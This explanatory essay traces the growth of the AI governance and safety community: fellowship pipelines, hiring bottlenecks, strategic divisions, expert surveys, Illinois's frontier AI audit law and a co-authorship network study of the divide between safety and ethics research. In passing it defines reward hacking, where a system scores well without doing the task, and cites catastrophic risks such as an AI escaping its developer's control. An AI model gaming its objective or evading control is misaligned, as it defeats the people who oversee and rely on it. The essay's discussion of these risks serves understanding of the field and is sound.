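A graduate worried about AI usually cannot go straight into a governance job, because employers want to see relevant work and a reference from someone they know. Fellowships provide both. During GovAI's three-month fellowship, each fellow completes a research project under a supervisor who can vouch for the work, attends seminars and question sessions with experts, and meets people who already work in the field.

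Some then take a longer position. GovAI supported 15 "research scholars" in 2025 on one-year contracts, covering subjects from European policy to national security. Scholars have moved on to the UK AI Security Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Microsoft. Others have stayed, such as John Halstead, whom GovAI gave a more permanent role. He now leads its threat modelling team, which works out how somebody might use AI to cause a disaster and how likely they would be to succeed.

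GovAI gives two figures for its 2025 fellowship. There is a record 74 people in the full-time programme in Garfinkel's introduction, but 81 "Seasonal Fellows" in the chapter on training, with no explanation there of the difference. The larger number is 125 per cent higher than in 2024, which implies 36 fellows that year. GovAI achieved part of the increase by adding a third intake, in Washington. Applications rose from 9,700 to 18,000 over the same period, so GovAI accepted fewer than one applicant in 200.

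About 60 per cent of GovAI's alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. Most of the others are studying, doing temporary work or working in another field, which can include technical AI safety. This is a good result for a three-month programme. But the figure cannot yet include most of the 2025 fellows, and it does not measure how many alumni would have found such a job anyway, since somebody chosen over 200 other applicants probably has other options.

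BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has taught more than 7,000 people with a team of just seven, according to 80,000 Hours, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. 80,000 Hours argues that if the course made each of those now in the field only 10 per cent more likely to enter it, BlueDot would deserve credit for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers, though the 10 per cent is an illustrative figure, not a measured one.

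The claim about 1,000 jobs is also hard to reconcile with McAleese's total of 1,100 FTEs for the entire field, including technical work. It is much more likely that BlueDot counts many jobs McAleese missed than that it has taught nearly everybody in AI safety.

### More candidates than posts

Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support new entrants, estimate that programmes across AI safety as a whole will train about 2,000 research fellows in 2026. Other estimates go up to 2,500. Even the lower estimate is nearly twice McAleese's figure for everyone working in AI safety in 2025. Many of the programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants.

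Most of these fellows do technical research. Perhaps 15 to 20 programmes prepare people for governance and policy, and together they may produce around 500 graduates a year. If 60 per cent wanted and found a lasting governance job, as at GovAI, they would need about 300 posts. A community of 500 to 650 FTEs that grows by 30 per cent a year adds only 150 to 195 posts. Departures create further vacancies, and some fellows find work in ministries or companies that headcounts leave out. Others complete more than one fellowship and are counted twice. Even so, the training programmes seem able to fill the available junior posts, and growth at this stage no longer depends on finding interested people.

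Employers nevertheless complain that they cannot hire. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, an article on the EA Forum, draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who run organisations or help them recruit. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. A recruiter said that at least 20 candidates in each round looked immediately qualified. Yet organisations left positions open for months, and some would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. One applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

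The same interviews include some of the few direct accounts of how public attention leads to applications. Five interviewees said that public debate about AI risk had reached professionals well outside the existing community, just as cuts in government, charities and large technology companies were putting experienced people out of work. The supply of applicants therefore depends partly on events unrelated to AI. The sample is small, and it over-represents enthusiasts because most of the job-seekers volunteered after reading an earlier article in the same series.

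The shortage is mostly of people with particular experience. 80,000 Hours says that IAPS received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied to help run it. Kairos and Constellation expect programmes to train about 300 people for non-research work in 2026, compared with 2,000 for research. Growing organisations need managers, fundraisers and communications staff, but few programmes train them. GovAI has responded with a new track in which people with experience in such work elsewhere will spend three months learning about AI governance.

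Senior staff are also scarce, which limits how many junior people an organisation can take on. New graduates need supervision, and most people in the field arrived too recently to provide it. More funding can't quickly fix this shortage, because a donor can double a think tank's budget in a year but researchers take much longer to become senior.

### How the community built itself

People had to build the path from reading about AI risk to working on it. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), examines how people in the field created and maintained it. The paper describes an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. According to the paper, this community formed as several overlapping communities merged, drawn together by effective altruism, longtermism and concern about threats to human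 survival.

Ahmed and colleagues looked at four kinds of activity: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Each both produces ideas and recruits people. A forecast that powerful AI will arrive soon gives readers a reason to change career, and a careers adviser can then suggest what to do. Some of those readers later write research and forecasts, which persuade others. A prize competition pays outsiders to spend a few weeks on the community's questions, and shows the organisers who is good at answering them.

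The paper opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums and eventually takes a job building language models at a technology company. In the evenings, the former student reads forum papers about making such models safer. The example shows how members spread into companies, universities and government while keeping a common set of ideas, which helps the community influence policy from many places at once.

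The study describes these practices in detail but does not measure how many people each one brought in. It also covers AI safety as a whole, so it may fit governance less well. For example, a lawyer who joined the EU AI Office to apply the AI Act may never have visited the forums. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Justin Hendrix, 2024) discusses the *First Monday* special issue that examined this culture alongside other questions about AI and power. The issue's editors argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science can publish. That critical setting matters when reading the description, although it does not make the description wrong.

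Drawing on the same study, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that a close-knit community with its own jargon may come to think too much alike. It also notes that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. This can affect hiring. In interviews reported in *New talent is coming to AI safety*, five people involved in recruitment described questions about values that tested whether candidates knew the community's vocabulary, events and programmes more than whether they could do the job. A civil servant with 20 years' experience might fail such a test when a recent fellow would pass. The practices that helped the community grow quickly may therefore now be slowing its access to senior staff.

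### Outside events or earlier funding

The community's rapid growth after 2022 has two plausible explanations. The first is that ChatGPT and the political response to it drew people in, and the community would have grown whatever its donors had done before. The second is that years of grants and training had produced people and organisations ready to expand, and these events only gave them the opportunity.

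Several facts suggest that outside events, rather than philanthropic money, were the main cause of growth. New organisations appeared much faster in 2023 and 2024 than before, and almost half of their staff work for government bodies, which philanthropists did not fund. A major source of philanthropic money also disappeared almost exactly when interest took off. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, had spent heavily in 2022 on groups concerned with AI risk. It closed when his company went bankrupt that November, the month ChatGPT was released. If philanthropic money had been the main cause, growth should have slowed in 2023.

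Supporters of the second explanation can point to a survey by Coefficient Giving, in which over 60 per cent of several hundred respondents named a specific field-building project as one of the most important influences on their choice of career. 80,000 Hours accepts that language models caused some of the growth, but doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without field-building. Both organisations do this work. The survey also reached only people who had already entered the field, and a funder is more likely to know those who came through programmes it pays for. A respondent's answer also doesn't rule out the other explanation. Somebody might become worried after using ChatGPT, take a BlueDot course, and name the course.

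The donors also helped to produce some of the events. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* notes that the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, was one of its grantees, and that others had contributed to the British summit and Biden's executive order. A funder has an obvious reason to claim credit for its grantees' successes, and the summit would probably not have happened without ChatGPT. But events and funding were not independent causes of the community's growth, since some of the money went to people who then helped to shape the events.

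The timing of the growth doesn't show what caused it. The jump in new organisations points to events, but percentage growth was nearly constant, which suggests that each generation of staff and trainees went on to create the next. Organisations also open some time after the decision to start them, so a group that opened in early 2023 may have planned its work and raised its money before ChatGPT was released. McAleese's list has more organisations from 2024 than from 2023, although Berger thought political interest had fallen by then. Donors may have kept the field growing without help from events, or it may simply take a year to set up an organisation after the event that inspired it.

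Most likely, events created much of the demand for advice on AI, and earlier funding influenced who met it. Governments would have needed this advice after 2022 in any case. Without GovAI and similar groups, they would probably have relied more on law firms, consultancies, standards bodies and academics with no particular interest in catastrophic risk. AI policy would still have boomed, but this community would have been a smaller part of it.

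Better evidence would require comparisons that nobody seems to have made. Researchers could check whether similar organisations appeared in countries that experienced the same events but had very little earlier field-building. They could also follow the thousands of applicants whom fellowships turn away. If most of those who narrowly missed a place at GovAI still work in AI governance a few years later, the training matters less than its providers believe.

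## How the work split into separate lines

People who joined the community after 2022 took up different kinds of work. Some estimate when dangerous systems might arrive, some draft bill text for state senators, and others test models for a government institute. They differ in the questions they ask, the strategies they favor, the jobs they do, the countries they work in, and the terms they use. These divisions cut across one another. For example, two lobbyists may have opposite ideas about what would make AI safe, and a lobbyist may agree with a historian about that without either reading the other's work.

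### Three kinds of question

Maas's literature review, *Advanced AI governance*, sorts research by the question it tries to answer.

*Problem-clarifying* research is about what makes advanced AI hard to govern. Some researchers try to predict when transformative AI will arrive. The "biological anchors" method, for example, estimates how much computing it would take to train a model as large as the human brain, then uses cost trends to estimate when somebody could afford it. Other researchers look for lessons in history. Maas cites figures showing that of the 74 states that have decided to build or use nuclear reactors, 69 have at some time seemed capable of pursuing nuclear weapons. Only ten acquired them, and another seven started programmes but abandoned them. This gives some hope that governments can hold back from a dangerous technology, although giving up nuclear weapons does not mean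 giving up a major source of economic growth, as giving up advanced AI might.

*Option-identifying* research is the study of who could influence AI and what tools they have, which Maas calls levers. One project is to map the supply chain for advanced chips. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print them and relies on Carl Zeiss in Germany for lenses, so a government that wanted to restrict the supply could start with these companies. Another project is to list what AI companies can do themselves, such as setting up an internal audit team or giving the board authority to pause research.

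*Prescriptive* work recommends a course of action, such as pausing AI development temporarily or permanently, or setting up international research centres where countries would build advanced AI together. A good proposal needs an account of the danger and a list of available tools, but in 2023 Maas found that the literature on the problem was better organised than that on concrete proposals.

Maas also mentions the researcher Sam Clarke's suggestion to divide the field instead by type of intervention, geographic hub, or "theory of victory", meaning a broad plan for how the arrival of transformative AI could go well.

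### Strategies that people combine and strategies that clash

Maas's earlier project, *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, took the last of these approaches. A strategic perspective, in his sense, is a loose cluster of views with four main parts: assumptions about the technology and the politics around it, a picture of success, favourite historical analogies, and near-term goals. Someone who wants to prevent AGI, for instance, might assume that nobody will learn to control it in time, define success as a world where nobody builds it, point to nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent, and campaign now for a treaty.

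Six of his fifteen perspectives show the range:

| Perspective | What its supporters would do |
|---|---|
| Partisan | Help a chosen developer or country to build transformative AI first, safely or with good values |
| Coalitional | Create a joint programme that prevents a race and shares the benefits |
| Anticipatory | Pass laws now that deal explicitly with future transformative AI |
| Path-setting | Write rules for today's AI that set good precedents for later systems |
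| Adaptation-enabling | Keep new institutions flexible enough to change when the technology does |
| Containing | Coordinate to delay transformative AI or never build it |

People can combine several of these strategies, and Maas thought a mixture was probably better than a single agreed strategy while so much remained uncertain. But some of them conflict. Supporters of anticipatory laws would talk openly to politicians about AGI, which some supporters of path-setting would rather avoid. Backing one side in a race would make a joint programme harder to arrange.

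In the comments, Maas said that by default he favoured a mix of six perspectives, including path-setting and adaptation-enabling. If transformative AI were about to arrive and researchers had a reasonable chance of solving alignment (making AI pursue the goals its designers intend), he would switch to anticipatory laws and technical work on the first AGI. If alignment looked almost hopeless, he would switch to containing. The same person could therefore move from writing rules for today's chatbots to campaigning against AGI altogether, depending on how soon they expect the technology to arrive and how hard they think it is to align.

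He also acknowledged that his legal background probably biased him towards regulation and against purely technical or unilateral plans.

### Jobs, countries and vocabularies

Making a new policy takes several kinds of work. *Position* (2024), a paper on technical talent in AI governance, describes a sequence that starts with research on tools for overseeing data, computing power, models and their release. Technical experts inside governing institutions then help to set priorities, turn them into concrete policies and enforce those policies. In the EA Forum discussion of *A Map to Navigate AI Governance*, two people who had separately drawn the chain of steps found that their versions matched almost exactly.

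People in the community mostly agree on the order of the steps, but each step requires different skills. Researchers ask whether a measure would reduce the danger. Drafters need wording that a court will read as they intended. Advocates have to know which legislators might vote for the bill and what would persuade them. Evaluators, who test what AI systems can do, need access to the models and a reliable way to measure them. Officials must apply the law with whatever staff and legal powers they have. Few people are good at all five.

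The work also split by location. *Creating a Standard for TAI Governance*, a 2025 proposal for a shared set of goals, argues that the United States, the European Union and China have taken diverging approaches, so each government has to work through the same problems alone. Specialists also find it hard to move between governments. Knowing how the European Commission negotiates a code of practice is of little use in Springfield, the capital of Illinois, and someone who has spent years building contacts in one capital has good reason to stay there.

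Differences in terminology reinforce the separation. European law, for example, regulates "general-purpose AI" rather than "frontier AI". *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* explains that specialists cannot treat such terms as interchangeable, because a statute's definitions determine what a regulator may do, and courts in many countries read an undefined term in its ordinary sense, which may not be what experts meant. Maas also cites Krafft and colleagues, who found that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers tend to define it by its resemblance to human performance. Krafft's team suggested that defining AI by comparison with humans might make policymakers think more about future threats.

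### Why a larger field divides

When the community had about a hundred members, most had to be generalists. A think tank with three employees cannot spare one to study only European technical standards, but one with 40 can, and GovAI now has separate teams for risk management and threat modelling. Specialization is the main benefit of growth, because a specialist can notice a mistake in a draft standard that a generalist would miss.

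Specialists also write for different audiences. Academics have to satisfy journal editors, who want an original argument that builds on earlier literature. A legislator's assistant wants two pages and some usable text before the hearing. LessWrong readers expect explicit probabilities and don't mind 10,000 words. Writers who want promotion, influence or an attentive reader learn their audience's terms and publish where that audience will look. After a few years, two people who began with the same worry may read different work, have different colleagues and use different names for the same idea.

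Differences of belief make the separation harder to overcome. Maas argued in *Strategic Perspectives on Long-term AI Governance* that people's assumptions about technology and politics lead them to value different research and recommend different actions. People can therefore ignore work without thinking it is badly done. For example, someone who expects AGI within two years has little reason to read about a treaty that would take ten to negotiate, and someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible may regard better safety tests as a distraction.

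Growth plausibly explains some of the divisions, but it cannot have created all of them. Dafoe had already separated technical, political and normative questions in 2018, and Maas described his fifteen perspectives in July 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The later growth probably gave existing lines of work their own staff, budgets and readers. Shared training and funding also work against division, since many members went through similar fellowships and one funder provided most of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025. A common background may keep people in contact after their work has diverged.

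### How far people disagree

Before most of this growth, the think tank Rethink Priorities tried to find out what the community wanted. In October and November 2022, it sent its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to 229 people it considered knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 replied. Open Philanthropy had commissioned the work because the field lacked strategic clarity.

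The survey asked respondents for their theory of victory and their estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI. It also listed 53 intermediate goals and asked how they would feel about funding for each one. An intermediate goal is more specific than "reduce the risk of AI accidents" but broader than a single project. The survey's example from global health was developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines. Respondents could also suggest their own goals.

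Rethink Priorities announced the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* in March 2023 but kept the distribution of answers out of the announcement. It put a summary in an online folder and asked readers to follow a policy on sharing it. A staff member explained in the comments on the EA Forum version that readers at first had to request access, but that anyone with the link could later open it. The announcement therefore shows how many options the field was considering, but not how strongly people disagreed about them. One reader new to AI governance said the list and responses had revealed how wide the range of possible work was.

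The answers also became outdated quickly. One of the survey's authors regretted that it had preceded ChatGPT and other events that created new opportunities to influence policy. Two training programmes still put the report on their reading lists, so newcomers in 2023 learned about the field's options partly from opinions that predated those events.

A second survey found much more agreement, because it asked instead about practices that a company building AGI might adopt. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 such practices, and 51 replied. Of those who replied, 98 per cent agreed that these companies should have outsiders audit their models. Overwhelming majorities also supported assessing risks before release and testing models for dangerous capabilities.

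People can agree that an audit is a good idea without agreeing that it matters much. The respondents did not have to choose between an audit and a treaty, or say how much delay they would accept. Rethink Priorities came closer to making respondents choose by asking about funding, though they could still welcome money for every goal on its list. In both surveys, the organisers selected the experts, and about half of them replied.

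Even widespread agreement may reflect fewer independent judgements than it appears to. *Advanced AI governance* raises this problem for forecasts of when AGI will arrive, since a few people's opinions can influence many others, who then seem to have reached the same conclusion separately. The same could easily happen with a list of recommended practices.

*Creating a Standard for TAI Governance* claims that experts already agree on enough for governments to start applying minimum standards. It groups recommendations from about 50 sources under three goals: finding out how to make transformative AI safe, ensuring that the systems people use are safe, and preparing society for disruption. But the paper tries to leave out controversial measures, and only six experts reviewed it. It is useful for showing that many proposals are compatible, but it offers little evidence about whether their supporters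 agree on priorities.

Experts outside the community are also divided. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about AI in 2035 and reported that they disagreed about almost everything. But more than 80 per cent expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5 per cent thought domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would keep up with the technology.

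### Halting, pacing or regulating AI

The most visible disagreement is about whether to let companies continue building more powerful systems. Some people want to *halt* development, forbidding it at least until researchers can show that it is safe. Others want to *pace* it by slowing it down, or by stopping it whenever safety work falls behind. A third group wants to *regulate* it, letting companies continue under legal duties such as publishing safety plans and reporting accidents.

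Over 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause, according to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), but many people who work on AI policy strongly criticized it, partly because of a growing conflict between those worried about present harms and those worried about future ones. A year earlier, Maas had listed "containing" among the perspectives the community had not explored enough. He was not convinced it deserved to be a major part of the community's work, but wanted somebody to study it.

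By 2025, two of the community's older organisations openly supported halting the development of superintelligence. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went further that year in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence.

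Other groups concentrated on rules for companies that continue developing AI. In 2026, the non-profit Secure AI Project supported an Illinois bill that would require developers to submit to outside audits. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, argued in *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* that AI companies currently "grade their own homework". This is an argument for outside checks, though someone who wanted to ban AI development could also make it. None of the nine more detailed aims in *Creating a Standard for TAI Governance* is to stop development, though one is greater government control of AI.

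Pacing lies between these positions. A company can promise to delay a model until its safeguards are ready, which is the idea behind responsible scaling policies, or a government can impose the delay. Company promises appeal more to people who think that companies can recognise danger in time and will stop when they do than to people who expect competition to make companies break them.

Halting, pacing and regulating AI are better understood as regions on a scale than as three separate camps. *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* offers EA Forum readers 21 positions. The first six involve subsidies to accelerate AI, the seventh is neutral, and the eighth and ninth are responsible scaling policies and a law like the one California's governor vetoed in 2024. The remaining 12, which begin with pauses, are for people who want something stronger than that law. The author warned that not everyone would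 put the positions in the same order.

People who disagree about how fast AI should develop can still support the same bill. Someone who wants a halt might welcome audits because they would reveal how unprepared companies are, while someone who wants AI to develop quickly might welcome them because they would reassure the public. Their alliance becomes harder to maintain if a politician asks whether audits are enough.

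### How outside audits became law in Illinois

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers when it enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). The act followed laws in California and New York (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), but neither of those requires an audit.

Researchers had helped make the idea of auditing models respectable. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues asked experts whether they agreed that companies should commission "third-party model audits" before releasing powerful models. They asked separately about tests for dangerous capabilities, which an auditor could use to decide whether a model was safe enough.

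According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the Californian and New York laws. This saved the drafters work and made it easier for companies to comply in all three states. The audit was one of the main provisions that SB 315 added.

New York's legislature had already passed a similar audit requirement in its RAISE Act, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that negotiators removed it after months of heavy industry influence. The research and the wording were both available, so the clause failed there because it lacked enough political support. Technology companies also lobbied fiercely against the Illinois bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them.

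Illinois legislators amended an AI accountability bill to settle practical questions about audits that a survey of experts could leave open. They clarified who may carry out an audit, what it should include and how to protect a company's confidential information, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. They made these changes in response to concerns from Republican senators, the advocacy group Secure AI Project, the AI developer Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency.

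The final requirement applies to frontier model developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this requirement an annual "compliance audit". The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements for its safety framework, a public document that explains how the company will manage catastrophic risks. These risks include an AI system helping to cause mass casualties or escaping its developer's control.

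Other lawyers describe the same clause differently. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) refers to "safety audits of frontier AI models", which sounds much closer to the original proposal. Cooley (2026) calls it "third-party verification" and compares it with audit requirements in the European Union's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act.

| Line of work | What it contributed | What it called the measure |
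|---|---|---|
| Research | Evidence that experts supported the idea | Third-party model audits |
| Evaluation | Tests that an auditor could use or check | Dangerous capabilities evaluations |
| Advocacy | A simple public argument and requests for amendments | An independent check on companies' safety commitments |
| Drafting | An addition to the Californian and New York template | An independent audit of compliance |
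| Legal advice | Explanations for the companies that must comply | Compliance audits, safety audits or third-party verification |
| Government | Enforcement by the state attorney general | A legal duty with civil penalties |

The differences in wording matter because an auditor can confirm that a company followed its framework without establishing that its model is safe. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes that the audits will check companies against their own standards, so a developer that promises little may find it easy to comply. Publishing the frameworks lets outsiders notice weak promises, but someone still has to compare the frameworks and press for better ones. A researcher who reads only that Illinois now requires "safety audits" might think this work is finished.

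Finding suitable auditors is the next difficulty. In *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Wisor said many people expected that AI companies could use one of the four largest accounting firms. Those firms have long checked whether clients followed their own procedures, but they have less experience judging whether a test for dangerous capabilities was any good, so they may need help from evaluators. Unless someone turns evaluation research into methods accountants can apply, the audit could end up checking only paperwork.

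According to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, the duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first becomes large enough for it to apply. The 2028 date is more than four and a half years after the GovAI survey. To someone who expects transformative AI before 2028, the requirement comes too late to matter much, while someone who expects it in the 2040s may see the requirement as an early precedent that other states can copy and improve.

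Private citizens cannot sue under the act, so enforcement depends on the Illinois attorney general. The office will need people who can tell a serious failure from a technical breach, the kind of expertise that *Position* argued governments need more of. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even $3 million is only 0.6 per cent of the annual revenue of a company that just meets the $500 million threshold, so a large developer could afford the fine and may worry more about the publicity.

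## The divide between safety and ethics researchers

The Illinois audits will examine how AI developers manage catastrophic risks. Discrimination by a program that screens job applicants is a different problem, and mostly different people study it. Research on catastrophe and loss of control is usually called *AI safety*, and research on unfair or unaccountable uses of AI is usually called *AI ethics*. Some researchers in the two fields have argued for years about which problems deserve more attention.

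### What the two fields care about

Safety researchers want increasingly capable AI systems to do what people intend, and want people to be able to correct them when they don't. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) broke this concern into five technical problems. They include *reward hacking*, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task, and *scalable oversight*, the difficulty of supervising a system that does more work than people can check. These problems already occur in existing systems, so many safety researchers would deny that they care only about the distant future. But they think the stakes rise with capability, and that humanity may not get a chance to correct the mistake if a very capable system pursues the wrong goal.

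Ethics researchers study what AI does to people, especially those with little say in how it is used. They ask whether a system treats different groups fairly, who is responsible when it causes harm, and whether people can understand and challenge its decisions. Roytburg and Miller (2025) explain in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that the field traces unfair results to institutions and past injustice as well as to code. Ethics researchers would reject the charge that they ignore the future, because today's decisions about surveillance, work and corporate power will shape it.

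A hospital that uses AI to decide which patients to see first needs answers to the questions of both safety and ethics researchers. A safety researcher might ask whether the system does what its designers intended, including during an epidemic unlike anything in its training data. An ethics researcher might ask who chose the designers' goal, whether the system serves some patients worse than others, and how a patient can appeal.

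*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI can also worsen other threats to human survival. For example, misinformation that destroyed trust between governments could make a war harder to stop.

### How the fields grew apart

According to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026), AI safety and AI ethics research both took shape in the mid-2010s but had different origins. Safety research grew out of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writing about AGI. Ethics research came from a longer tradition of studying how technology affects society, and gained momentum when companies and governments began using systems that caused documented harm.

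The fields also publish in different places. Ethics has two main conferences, AIES and FAccT, which both began in 2018. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference entirely of its own. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) tried to collect safety research for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, they found that it was often released as preprints and blog posts. A student entering one field could therefore spend years without meeting anyone from the other.

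By 2020, people on both sides were already hostile. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) recounts how the researcher Seth Baum distinguished "presentists", who wanted to focus on existing and near-term AI, from "futurists", who preferred to focus on AI that might transform the world. Some presentists called long-term worries an overblown distraction, while some futurists thought their own problems were far more important than any near-term ones. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) urged both camps to cooperate on policy.

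ChatGPT gave the quarrel a much larger audience. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes opponents arguing on Twitter, at conferences and in the press, and making public bets. It names money and competition among the causes. After AI scientists and executives signed the statement on extinction risk in May 2023, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) replied that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. It argued that a "rogue human" using AI was likely to cause any harm feared from a rogue AI, and much sooner.

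### Measuring the divide with a network

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how rarely the two fields work together. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine were general conferences on machine learning or language processing, and the other three were AIES, FAccT and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

They searched these papers for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". This left 11,831 papers, many of them irrelevant. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to keep only papers whose titles and abstracts showed that their main subject was safety or ethics. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and one agreed with 109 of them and the other with 113. The final set had 6,442 papers.

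Roytburg and Miller counted a paper as "pure" safety if all its matching terms came from the safety list, and as "pure" ethics if they all came from the ethics list. Only 609 papers, or 9.5 per cent, were "mixed", with terms from both lists. They labelled each author in the same way, using the terms in all of that author's papers. They then dropped everyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 authors: 1,233 pure safety, 1,003 pure ethics and 2,328 mixed. They linked two authors if the pair had written a paper together.

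A smaller network shows how their measures work. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol study safety, while Dan, Erin and Frank study ethics. Everyone has written a paper with both others in their group, which makes six links. Carol has also written one with Dan, for a total of seven.

*Homophily* is the share of links that join members of the same group. Here it is six out of seven, or 86 per cent. Four links involve a safety researcher, and three of those join two safety researchers, so the figure for safety alone is 75 per cent. The figure for ethics is the same. The overall figure is higher because the link between Carol and Dan is counted in both groups' figures but only once in the total.

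The *shortest path* between two people is the route with the fewest links. Ann can reach Frank in three steps, through Carol and Dan. Every path between the groups passes through both of them, so if Carol had never entered research, nobody in safety could reach anybody in ethics.

A *null model* shows what to expect by chance. One way to build it is to keep the links and reassign the six labels at random. Homophily then averages 40 per cent, and one reassignment in ten produces the original 86 per cent, so a network this small proves very little. Carol and Dan remain the main go-betweens whatever their labels, because the others are still connected through them. Another way is to rewire the links at random while keeping each person's number of links the same. Roytburg and Miller ran both kinds of null model 1,000 times.

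### How separate the researchers are

In the real author network, homophily was 83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 per cent for safety alone and 68.2 per cent for ethics alone. The network has many mixed authors, but links between them aren't needed to explain the higher overall figure. For every 100 links between safety and ethics, the two groups' percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1 per cent, are within the same group. This is the same effect as Carol and Dan's link, and the formula reproduces all the other overall homophily figures that Roytburg and Miller give.

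If people with these numbers of links chose co-authors without regard to field, homophily would be about 51 per cent. The method inflates the difference, though, because it labels people using the same papers that link them, and shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this. Two people who write a paper together both pick up its terms, so collaboration makes their labels more alike. Someone with only pure safety papers can't have a co-author with only pure ethics papers, because their joint paper would change at least one of the labels.

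If the calculation had used only pure authors, homophily would have been 100 per cent. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have assigned at least some mixed authors to safety or ethics, perhaps according to which terms those authors used more often. They don't explain how, although the assignment affects half the network.

They also built a network of papers, linking any two that shared an author. This is a fairer test because the links come from authors' other work rather than from the words that determine a paper's label. Homophily in this network was 71.2 per cent, compared with about 52 per cent if links were unrelated to subject. This measure also shows a divide, but a narrower one. Fewer than half of the links involving a safety paper joined it to another safety paper.

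The results for paths are weaker evidence of a divide. Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9 per cent of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the labels. But only 15.0 per cent of pairs within ethics were connected within five steps, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be that close to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. The search terms may partly explain this, since in a test they missed a fifth of known ethics papers but only about a tenth of safety papers.

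Pairs from the same field averaged 19.3 per cent, also below the shuffled figure. Pure authors were probably less connected to everyone. People who publish a lot have more co-authors and more chances to write about both subjects, so they tend to be mixed authors, but shuffling labels some of them pure. The gap between the fields is clearer over short distances. Within three steps, 1.8 per cent of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 2.3 per cent of ethics pairs and 4.1 per cent of safety pairs. By seven steps, there was no statistically significant difference.

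### Whether a few people hold the fields together

Roytburg and Miller argue that communication between safety and ethics researchers depends on a small elite. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the two fields. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, they were still on 52.9 per cent. Most of this concentration therefore arises because a few researchers have many co-authors, and only about five percentage points relate to the two fields.

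Roytburg and Miller also describe the connection as extremely fragile, because the share of paths through top authors fell when they removed the best-connected people. They write that it fell far faster than in the null models. Their own figures for the top 5 per cent of authors contradict this:

| Authors removed | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
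| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

After 200 removals, the share had fallen by 37 percentage points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links. The top 1 per cent's share fell to zero after 100 removals in all three cases, which is unsurprising because the group contains about 46 people. A falling share doesn't mean that the fields have lost contact, because the remaining paths may run through other people.

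Homophily better supports a milder claim, that prominent researchers have more than their share of links across the divide. It rose from 83.1 to 90.7 per cent after Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors. But those 400 people are nearly 9 per cent of the network, and most fields would look different after losing so many leading members at once.

### What the papers discuss

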